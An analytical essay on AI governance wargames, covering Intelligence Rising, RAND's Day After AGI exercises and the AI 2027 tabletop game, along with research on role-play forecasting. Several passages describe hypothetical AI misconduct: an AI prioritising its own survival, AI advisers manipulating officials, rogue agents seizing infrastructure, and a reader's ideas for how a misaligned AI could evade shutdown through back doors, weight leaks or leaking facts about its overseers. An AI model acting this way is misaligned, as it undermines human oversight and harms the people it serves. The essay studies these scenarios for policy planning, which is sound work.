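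Players agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly in only a few games, and cheating was common in those. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and cheating was harder when the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The question itself may have given some players the idea. But players also rarely prioritized audits of AI laboratories, which would have made cheating harder, even though the rules allowed them to. People drafting a real treaty can check whether it provides for such audits.

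National blocs also formed without instruction. The facilitator introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, yet their players spent most turns planning together at one table. American companies usually sided with their own government too, but they wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation, and acted without its knowledge far more often than the Chinese company did. In quite a few games they agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. The blocs may reflect the real incentives of companies in the two countries, or only what the players believed about them. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and the facilitators warn that players who felt confident in a role did not necessarily portray it accurately.

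The same doubt applies to China's good safety record in the games. Players representing the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI, and the study describes them as steadier and more predictable than the Americans. Over the years the facilitators, who say they are strongly committed to Western values, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Their change of view rests partly on how the players, most of them Western, imagined the Chinese government would act.

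Theft was among the most common events. Players stole the weights of AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training) or the methods behind them, and their victims often discovered the loss only near the end of the game. The designers had given every team a score for cyber power and a way to use it in secret, so the number of thefts partly reflects how easy the rules made it to steal. But the players themselves chose to neglect their own defences and to lie a great deal. In most games they condemned in public what they were doing in private. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power, and a theft on the last turn could reverse the race. This finding is useful even if the rules exaggerate it, because an AI company can test its security without believing anything else about the game.

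The study's gravest warning is that the bloc in second place may attack the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI, as happened in quite a few games. Most of these attacks seem to have been cyber operations, but some were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly to gain control of its chip factories. This slowed AI development without stopping it and made the world less stable.

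Careful safety work by the leader did not prevent such attacks, because the losing side feared that even a safe AI would permanently lock in its rival's values and power. Military conflict never improved a game's outcome. The facilitators write that they have become significantly more worried about a war over AI. They now think a good outcome often requires an advance agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states.

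The reasoning is plausible, and a government could act on it. But the rules make an attack more tempting than it would be in reality. Second place earns nothing, so a team that is about to lose in the last ten minutes risks nothing by starting a war. A real government would suffer the retaliation. The designers could test how much this matters by running the same scenario with a reward for the runner-up, such as a shared victory for any state that keeps its autonomy. If attacks became rare, the scoring would explain much of the present result. If they continued, the warning would be much stronger, and the proposed agreement might not be enough to prevent a war.

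### Later versions

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out every game that used it, so their study describes the older rules and doesn't compare the two versions. A comparison could help explain their finding that government players were slow to act. If these players were slow because they couldn't think of good policies, a set of ready-made ones should help them. If they still acted late, a lack of ideas can't have been the main problem.

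The charity behind the game, Technology Strategy Roleplay, also began running what it calls high-stakes games, which bring together people from government, industry and civil society. By April 2024 it had held two of three planned games in partnership with an AI consultancy, and had pledged up to £200,000 towards a related documentary. CSER describes surveys of players before and after Intelligence Rising to measure its effects, but the *Futures* article, published in February 2025, still listed that research as under way.

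Google DeepMind has since followed Intelligence Rising's example in helping to design a game about how AI may affect science and society, which Brammer, Vora and colleagues describe in *Science 2030*. They chose science partly because its funders, officials, academics and corporate laboratories want different things and work at different speeds. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, the charity and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented the game at the SXSW London session *Decision-Making at the Edge* as a way to try out the next five years of AI in science.

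## Crisis exercises for officials: RAND's Day After series

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are much more tightly scripted than Intelligence Rising, in which the players' choices shape a decade or more of events and the facilitator decides what each move achieves. RAND writes the crisis beforehand, nobody rolls dice, and the players spend two hours working out what to advise the president. RAND is less interested in the advice than in what the players found they didn't know or didn't have when they tried to give it.

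### The Day After method

Ten to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser, who convened the meeting. Smith and colleagues, who describe the method in detail in their account of the Robot Insurgency exercises, ask for only light role-play. Whoever plays the Treasury secretary, for example, speaks for the department's interests but can depart from them, and needn't imitate any real secretary. The crisis usually happens 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario states otherwise, politics, alliances and the weak points of computer systems are much the same as today, so players can rely on what they already know.

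The exercise has two turns. In turn 1, an expert briefs the group on the crisis, using imaginary intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions. The players discuss their goals, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drafted, and recommend a way forward. In turn 2, the expert reports that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks them to reassess their first response. Some groups also try backcasting, starting from the disaster and asking what earlier steps could have prevented it or limited the damage.

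A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then compare the notes from several runs to identify the judgements that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the playbooks they wished someone had written. The results go into an after-action report, which describes what players decided and what the organisers conclude from it. The analysts have a good deal of discretion because they include needs that a discussion only implied as well as those that players stated. For example, if a group argued about whether a power station could run without its network, an analyst might reasonably record a need for manual controls, even if nobody had asked for them.

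The method is older than the interest in AGI. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), a critical history of such exercises, traces the name to a 1983 television film, seen by 100 million Americans, about the aftermath of a nuclear war. RAND turned the idea into a planning method in the early 1990s and used it for a series of games about cyberattacks.

Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat an exercise many times with different audiences. By October 2025, according to Girven, the team had held 52 runs using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a web page about the series, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Few other AI games have been run so often, and the repetition lets RAND check whether later groups notice the same problem as the first.

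### Robot Insurgency

Four groups played this scenario over two months starting in spring 2025. It opens in late 2025 or early 2026, somewhat sooner than the method's usual 12 months ahead. A huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and according to an intelligence assessment, similar attacks have occurred around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

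Turn 2 takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players review their turn 1 recommendations and decide what to do now.

The four groups differed a great deal in who took part.

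| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government as principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. In the first three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. When the after-action report describes what "participants" wanted, it is therefore mostly describing analysts playing cabinet members. But the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, so anything Smith and colleagues report happening in all four exercises also happened among officials.

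RAND chose the officials partly for their interest in AI. It started with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect. It also followed up recommendations and invited policymakers who had worked on the subject or asked to hear more. A real Principals Committee would probably include more people who had never thought about a rogue AI agent. In turn 1, those people might take longer to consider that possibility, or dismiss it.

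### Why attribution decided the response

In every run, the players spent part of turn 1 discussing who had carried out the attack, because the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States would have to respond forcefully and deter or forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States and China would have to work together to lock down networks before it spread further.

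The United States can't mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on its computer networks. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that it was a rogue AI and a 20% chance that it was terrorists. China is the most likely culprit, but preparing for a confrontation would have a 50% chance of antagonising a country whose help Washington needs. Cooperating with China is equally likely to be wrong, and would in that case give China more time and perhaps a closer look at American defences. Doing a little of each might be worse than either. Better evidence about the culprit would therefore help a great deal, and players in all four runs suggested that the government invest in ways of tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

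RAND's design ensured that attribution would come up, because the scenario withheld the culprit's identity and the organisers asked the players to consider who it was. The players themselves worked out that the responses ruled one another out, mainly because of relations with China. This result is useful because a government can examine the reasoning even if it finds the scenario's robots in Los Angeles implausible. The same conflict would arise after any major cyberattack in which China was one suspect among several and a possible partner against the others.

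The three suspects can overlap. An AI agent could come from a Chinese laboratory and escape by accident, or a terrorist group could release one and lose control of it. The players saw part of this problem and wanted to be able to identify an AI agent's origin or owner and to find out whether the attack was deliberate. Knowing where the software came from would not be enough to decide whether to treat Beijing as an enemy.

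Fear of another attack made the decision harder. Players in every run wanted to know what might come next, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards disruptive preventive measures. A committee in this position has reason to act before it knows who was responsible. In the exercise, players find out in turn 2, after a week. A real investigation could take months and identify only a probable culprit, but none of the four groups had to sustain a policy under those conditions.

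The players also looked for no-regret actions outside infrastructure and data centres. They wanted to strengthen the defences of military communications and command systems, and to prepare plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. These actions would give the committee something useful to do while investigators worked, but the players doubted that the government could carry some of them out.

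### What the players found they lacked

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected, but questioned whether the United States could do so on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first. They had nothing better to start from than the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too broad for deciding which individual facilities, such as pumping stations, to take offline.

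A targeted shutdown would require the government to know which systems are in use and to have arrangements with the companies that make and operate them, including foreign companies, since many robots may be imported. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker who controls the software could disable a software switch. The two groups that discussed the idea while backcasting also worried about security and civil rights. An attacker could exploit a switch that stops every delivery robot in a city, and a government could misuse it.

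Once they knew they faced a rogue AI, players in all four runs wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They asked for a way to analyse AI models quickly, either inside government or through a partnership with AI companies, where most of the expertise is. They also wanted backup systems for infrastructure that the agents had damaged beyond recovery. All four groups thought a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI would help, provided the two governments set it up before a crisis.

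Every group's plan for turn 2 required large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and the public. Apparently only one of the four groups noticed that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network needed for this coordination. Its players asked for a separate, secure means of communication. This supports running the same scenario more than once, since RAND might not have heard the idea with only three runs.

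The exercise also revealed a disagreement that new equipment wouldn't settle. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither reached a consensus. Some players thought the danger might justify asking civilians to help, even by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that people might make the damage worse by smashing equipment needed to end the crisis. Both groups wanted a plan for public messages, but the disagreement may be more informative than that request, because the plan can't be written until someone decides what it should ask people to do.

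Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks, but the players didn't have to pay for any of them. Almost any protection will seem worth having in a two-hour discussion of a catastrophe, so the list shows what well-informed people would want in such a crisis but not what a government should buy first. RAND could learn more about priorities by giving each group a limited imaginary budget at the end of the exercise. If most groups spent it on secure communications and few on counterattack weapons, that result would be more useful to an official than another request for both.

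### What a fixed second turn leaves out

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' choices in turn 1 apparently can't change what happens in turn 2. Whether a group orders an immediate shutdown of every connected robot in the country or does almost nothing, a week later the agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The players never find out whether the shutdown would have contained the agents, or how many hospitals it would have closed. Nobody plays the Chinese government, the AI companies or the agents, so none of them react to what the players do. A group that asks Beijing for help, for example, doesn't learn whether it would get any.

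The exercise is therefore close to the looser kind of tabletop exercise that emergency planners use. But because the story is fixed, every group faces the same second crisis, and RAND can compare their responses. In a free-form game, the groups might face very different situations by that point. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so the comparison isn't exact.

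The exercise also can't show how likely a robot insurgency is, because RAND wrote the AI agents' escape into the scenario, so it would happen in every run. The players' view that an effective response might be nearly impossible also depends on the scenario, in which the agents had already spread almost everywhere. If the scenario had confined the agents to three data centres, the players might have been much more optimistic.

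Smith and colleagues propose later runs in which some players can trace the attack quickly or face the same attack on better-protected infrastructure. RAND could then compare their decisions with those of earlier groups to see whether these capabilities made a difference. If players who learned within an hour that a rogue AI was responsible still prepared to confront China, faster attribution would be worth less than the first four groups believed. Other groups might criticise a playbook drafted in advance. RAND would still need engineers and experiments on real systems to find out whether the players' decisions would stop the attack.

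### Races, viruses and lost jobs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, covers six runs of a crisis exercise that involves no attack. In turn 1, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

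The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They then disagreed about what an AGI would be worth. Those who thought the first country to build one would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures to act in time. They considered measures that might speed up American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Many also discussed helping American companies through investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data.

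As in Robot Insurgency, the recommendations depended on a judgement that the players couldn't make with confidence, in this case whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead. Investigators may eventually establish who carried out a cyberattack, because it has already happened, but this question is about the future, and its answer depends partly on what people mean by AGI. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess this advantage quickly. It isn't clear that any amount of preparation could provide a reliable answer during a crisis, so a government might do better to decide beforehand what it would do without one.

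The series also covers cyberattacks, in a scenario called Cyber Surprise, and biological weapons, in Viral Uplift. Shenk and colleagues held ten exercises on Viral Uplift with 119 participants, more than twice as many as in the Robot Insurgency exercises. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus spreads while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. They also had to consider how much legitimate science and business they would sacrifice for security.

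The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This recommendation is stronger than most in the series because it doesn't depend on who made the virus or whether AI was involved. A system that detects an unfamiliar infection early would also help in a natural pandemic, so a health ministry could justify the investment without discussing AI. That also means the exercises add little to the case for it. The players' other requests, such as monitoring the spread of AI-enabled weapons and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence, depend much more on whether the scenario's threat is realistic.

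In the economic exercises, the harm was unemployment and social unrest rather than an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. Some games used the Economic Crisis scenario and others used Business and Civil Society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and the report concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. Because the games were about AI causing profound economic disruption, players could hardly have ignored job losses. The games are therefore better evidence that people from different sectors think the government lacks suitable tools than that the disruption will happen that quickly.

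RAND has also asked what people outside government could do. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on observations from five tabletop exercises, interviews and a review of earlier research. It recommends that AI developers set up formal routes for reporting risks to senior management, and that smaller businesses at least keep an inventory of how they use AI and let a person override it in important decisions. Large customers, investors and insurers could reward safer companies, while employers and unions could plan for retraining. Many of these steps are possible under existing law. Because the report combines three kinds of evidence, it is hard to tell which recommendations came from the exercises and which an analyst could have found in the literature.

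### The method in Europe

RAND Europe used the method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a programme with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one exercise in each country, in which fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the officials' government had publicly supported and funded the model's developer.

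This put the players in an awkward position that the American scenarios didn't include. To act against the developer, ministers would have to admit their own failure and damage a company they regarded as a national asset. They also relied on that company to tell them how dangerous its model was. Without agreed thresholds for what counted as a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

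In turn 2, a rival releases a model with equivalent abilities and few safeguards. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The government's influence over the FlowGPT developer is now of little use, because restricting one company no longer keeps the capability away from criminals. RAND Europe wrote this reversal into the scenario, so the players didn't discover it, but it forces officials to consider whether a policy that works on a domestic company would still work after a rival releases a competing model.

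The players wanted a way to evaluate AI models independently, a prior review of weaknesses in government systems and infrastructure, and rules about what developers must tell the government. They said public funding and government contracts could give ministers some leverage to obtain that information. A finance ministry, for example, could require this disclosure in its next contract.

### Patterns across the scenarios

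RAND promised from the beginning to compare results across scenarios. Sytsma's report combines two of them, but both concern the economy and society. The separate reports on the security scenarios suggest a broader pattern. Across the 13 runs they cover, players facing very different crises wanted governments to have their own technical expertise. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted a team that could quickly analyze an AI model. In Two Moonshots, they wanted to check whether a company had really built AGI, and in Europe they wanted to judge a model's dangers without relying on its developer.

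The scenarios encouraged this answer, since each gave the players a technical question they couldn't settle themselves. RAND staff also wrote the scenarios and interpreted the notes, so the reports aren't independent of one another. But a government can easily check the finding without an exercise, by counting its employees who can evaluate an advanced AI model and finding out how long they would need to get access to one. If it has only six such people and they would need three weeks, that is a problem even if a robot insurgency is implausible.

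Lawson objects to exercises of this kind when the scenario itself is treated as evidence of a threat. He accepts that planning for an uncertain future is important. But he argues that for thirty years, people telling stories about cyber catastrophe have presented disaster as inevitable, assumed that the public would panic, and used the resulting fear to promote policies that benefit themselves. He mainly criticizes AI companies and the news coverage of their rehearsals, but he traces their approach back to RAND's earlier games. In the Robot Insurgency runs where players discussed the public, their first concern was indeed to prevent panic, although the exercise did not test how the public would behave.

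RAND doesn't sell AI models, so the charge of self-interest fits it less well than it fits the companies. But it paid for the Robot Insurgency exercises partly with gifts from donors who have long supported work on the dangers of AI, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. RAND says donors don't influence its findings. The greater risk is that readers see officials and experts seriously discussing rogue AI for two hours and take this as a sign that the crisis is likely, when the participants were discussing it because RAND had asked them to.

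Lawson's example is a Day After study that RAND published in 1996 to help the Pentagon's research agency decide how to invest in network security. In its scenario, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours during a crisis in the Middle East. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson wrote in October 2026 that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Anyone who had used the scenario to prepare specifically for a war with Iran would have overestimated the threat from cyberattacks relative to its other responses. But one case can't show that the method fails, and research on network security could still have been useful against other attackers.

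## Games that start from a dated forecast: the AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, starts every game from the same detailed forecast and lets players' choices determine what happens next. RAND, by contrast, writes its crises in full and asks players only for advice. The drawback of starting from a forecast is that every game begins with the organisers' view of where AI is going.

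### Taking over the story

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a standard version in which 8 to 14 people play for about four hours. The game opens in April 2027 of the written scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy, and AI is speeding up AI research in both countries.

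The project starts the game in April 2027 because it considers that the last point at which its scenario is anywhere near a robust prediction. It thinks that no AI company is likely to have good enough security to keep China out, and that governments are unlikely to intervene much before a company automates research engineering. After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves. *AI 2027* relies heavily on extending straight lines for 2025 and 2026, such as the growth of computing power and of test scores. For 2027, it gives a plausible range of up to five times slower or faster than the progress it describes. The game therefore brings in players at about the point where extrapolation stops working, which is a sensible way to combine forecasting with war games.

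The organisers can change the game's starting date as their expectations change. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a 2026 notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts the game in January 2028, when a leading American company has an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players play the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and the company's leadership and safety team. Each should act as the real party would, given what it knows and wants. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months.

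The project has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Sometimes the governments don't watch closely enough and the leading company ends up with the power. Every run has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. The project gives no counts beyond these. Readers can infer little from how often runs reach superintelligence, because AI advances at the scenario's pace unless the players stop it.

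### Playing the AI

Adler sat at a conference table with about a dozen people. Players representing the American president and the president's chief of staff sat opposite, and a man representing the entire AI safety community sat to the left. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's goals. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. It gained new abilities every round and became better at training more powerful successors.

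The dice represent the organisers' belief, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. In another version of the exercise, the AI player draws from a distribution of aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. Either way, the organisers choose the odds. If six out of ten possible draws are misaligned, about six runs in ten will feature a misaligned AI, whatever the real chance is. The runs can still show how people behave after each kind of draw, for example whether the company's safety team finds out what the AI wants before giving it more responsibility.

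Adler points out that the AI is supposed to become much cleverer than the person playing it, so a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than Adler's. Dice can't correct for this, so if the humans win, it may be only because a person was playing the AI. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but then the AI's power depends on how generous the facilitator is.

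### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played two versions of the exercise that differed mainly in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was worried and competent instead, and considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected the real companies, governments and safety researchers to act, and the AIs won easily.

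Kwa attributes the outcomes of the two games to bargaining power. In the first game, the United States could carry on if talks failed and would probably win the race, though at some risk of losing control of its AI. China was therefore glad to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back its counterproposal, because they feared opposing the United States. In the second game, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and wasn't afraid of its own AI.

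The AI in the second game wanted power but had some ethical limits. In their safety tests, the American companies looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem. As AI improved, everyone with influence came to need AI advisers, and the advisers used the humans' quarrels to get what they wanted. During a power struggle inside one American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. At another point, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became even more important, because each month's output of new chips was a larger share of the computing power that remained.

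These stories are useful for generating ideas, but two runs are weak evidence that the choice of government caused the different endings. If the choice made no difference and humans won half of all games, the chance of a win in the first game and a loss in the second would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If humans instead won 80% of games with a cautious Washington and 20% with a cautious Beijing, the chance of the same results would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the second a probability of about 72%. If the organisers ran each version five times and always got the same endings as Kwa, that probability would be over 99%.

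The two games may also have differed in other ways, such as the players and the goals that the AI drew. The Chinese government's position in the second game didn't exactly match the American government's in the first, because China had to worry about American dominance as well. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought the players could have pushed harder for an early deal and wanted to run that version again. If a bolder team won, the earlier team's play would be a better explanation for its loss than China's position.

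The argument about bargaining power doesn't depend on how many times anyone has played. *AI 2027* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 12% in mid-2026, and an analyst could work out how much more China would need before a threat to keep racing worried Washington. In July 2026 the project published *AI 2040*, a written counterpart to the first game in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". An easy win in a game like the first suggests that a pause might work if a capable American government wanted one, but the organisers assumed such a government from the start.

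Kwa also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. Players can't test whether an AI adviser would persuade a minister, so someone has to decide on the spot. Another participant complained about such decisions in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. This player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, but felt that the facilitator had time only for quick improvised rulings. The player had the same complaint about The Endgame, the live game in Berkeley, and thought an hour and a half of it was about as instructive as six or more hours of the AI Futures exercise. Rushed rulings are probably most harmful for unusual moves, because the facilitator is least likely to have considered them beforehand and games are especially useful for discovering them.

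### Games that shape the forecast that shapes the games

*AI 2027* lists about 25 tabletop exercises among its influences, though the project's page says "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They first finished the disastrous ending, in which the race continues, and later added a more hopeful branch. The finished scenario is now the starting point for further exercises.

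It is reasonable to use games to get ideas for a scenario, or a scenario to start a game, but agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Players who begin in the middle of a race, just after China has stolen an American model, will probably keep racing and hacking. The Montréal notice recommends that players read *AI 2027* beforehand, and the facilitator in Adler's session came from the team behind it. The starting point, the reading or the facilitator could each explain why a game resembles the scenario, and the race in the scenario may itself come partly from earlier games.

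A gap in the war games can also carry over into the scenario, since the authors can hardly learn from a game about a move that no player thought of. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company catches a misaligned AI called Agent-4 and cuts off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate. A reader asked online why Agent-4, which ran the company's cybersecurity, didn't see this coming. The reader suggested that it could have hidden a back door in the network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked embarrassing facts about the staff who wanted to stop it. One of the authors called this perhaps the best objection the team had received. The author thought some of these moves were riskier for the AI than the reader did, but admitted that none of them had happened in the team's war games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

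A better test would start from a different scenario, such as one of the high-quality alternatives for which the project offers $2,500. If players who hadn't read *AI 2027* began with slower progress and no stolen model, and still ended up in a race to superintelligence, that would be much better evidence that the race doesn't depend on the original forecast.

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the original exercise once to learn how it worked, then rewrote it around animal welfare for a conference while keeping the race. It revised the exercise again for the Warsaw game in September 2025. That game's scenario opens in January 2029, with China exporting a system of AI-run chicken farming called Golden Wing. The game lasted three hours and had four rounds. The US players banned cultivated meat, and campaigns against Golden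 Wing in Africa failed because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the company had AGI and could replace them, and the government then ordered the company to fire them.

Every run that Sentient Futures describes moved towards a war between the United States and China. All of them started from the format's fast AI progress and great-power rivalry, so they are weak evidence of how likely such a war is. Sentient Futures doesn't present the game as a prediction. If it ran the game again, it would require more of the players' actions to concern animals. The players did learn something about their own preparedness that doesn't depend on the scenario. One called the animal organisations "woefully underprepared" and doubted that any had worked out a proper strategy.

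### How the forecast has held up

The written scenario, unlike the game, contains dated predictions that people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% | 74.5% |
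| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that progress on the measurable ones was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. The year began 21 months after the scenario was published, and at 65% of the pace those 21 months become 32, so the change would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The 65% is an average across categories, which they preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%.

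Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. By then they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so this estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

The authors moved their expected dates later during 2025 and then moved them earlier. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop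 using it for programming. In August the authors moved their dates slightly earlier again. These dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible and that no government slows it down, so they leave out the decisions that the game is about.

For the same reason, the scenario's good marks don't mean the game is accurate. Every prediction graded so far concerns the period before the players take over, and predicting revenue correctly is not evidence of whether a president would agree to a pause. The prediction closest to the game's subject, which did badly, was about China. *AI 2027* has China's leaders merge the country's best AI researchers into one group in mid-2026 and send most new chips to a single site. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that this apparently hadn't happened. The mistake was the authors', not the players', but it concerns the kind of government decision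 that players have to make for China.

The grades are more useful for checking the opening position. Lifland and colleagues found Chinese AI about four months behind the best American models, fairly close to the six months in the scenario. They still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. But the American companies are much closer together than AI 2027 predicted. The January 2028 version still gives players only one leading company, so a president who wants a pause has one chief executive to persuade. If several companies were level, each could refuse to stop unless the others did too.

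## How often role-played forecasts come true

Nobody can yet check players' answers about whether one AI company would stop if its rivals did. But Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested role-play on other conflicts, whose outcomes he already knew. His experiments are the main direct evidence on how often people who act out a conflict reach the same decision as the real parties. He took up the subject partly because a power company had ignored a role-play and regretted it.

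### Acting out conflicts that had already ended

In 1975 Syria dammed the Euphrates and began filling the reservoir. Iraq, which depended on the river for almost all its water, threatened to bomb the dam. Troops gathered on the border, and Saudi Arabia called the two governments together. Green changed the names in this story and had groups of students act out the conflict. Each group had to match its result to one of three decisions: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water. In nine of the ten groups Syria released water, as it did in reality.

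Green (2002) describes the procedure, now called simulated interaction, in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Each student received one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. The students then formed groups with one player for each role, put on name badges and improvised. They could hold formal meetings or talk privately, and most had between 30 minutes and an hour. Groups that ran out of time recorded the decision they thought they would have reached.

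Green compared these groups with two sets of forecasters who did no acting. The first were students who read about the conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely, a method called unaided judgement. The second were game theorists, recruited by emailing 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, of whom 21 sent forecasts. They had a median of about six years' experience and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. All three sets of forecasters worked from the same account and the same list of possible decisions. A forecast counted as correct only if it matched what the real parties had done.

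Over six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37% of the time, the students using unaided judgement 28% and the role-playing groups 64%. Random picks from the lists would have been right 27% of the time. The role-play figure comes from 933 people but only 158 forecasts, because each group produces one forecast.

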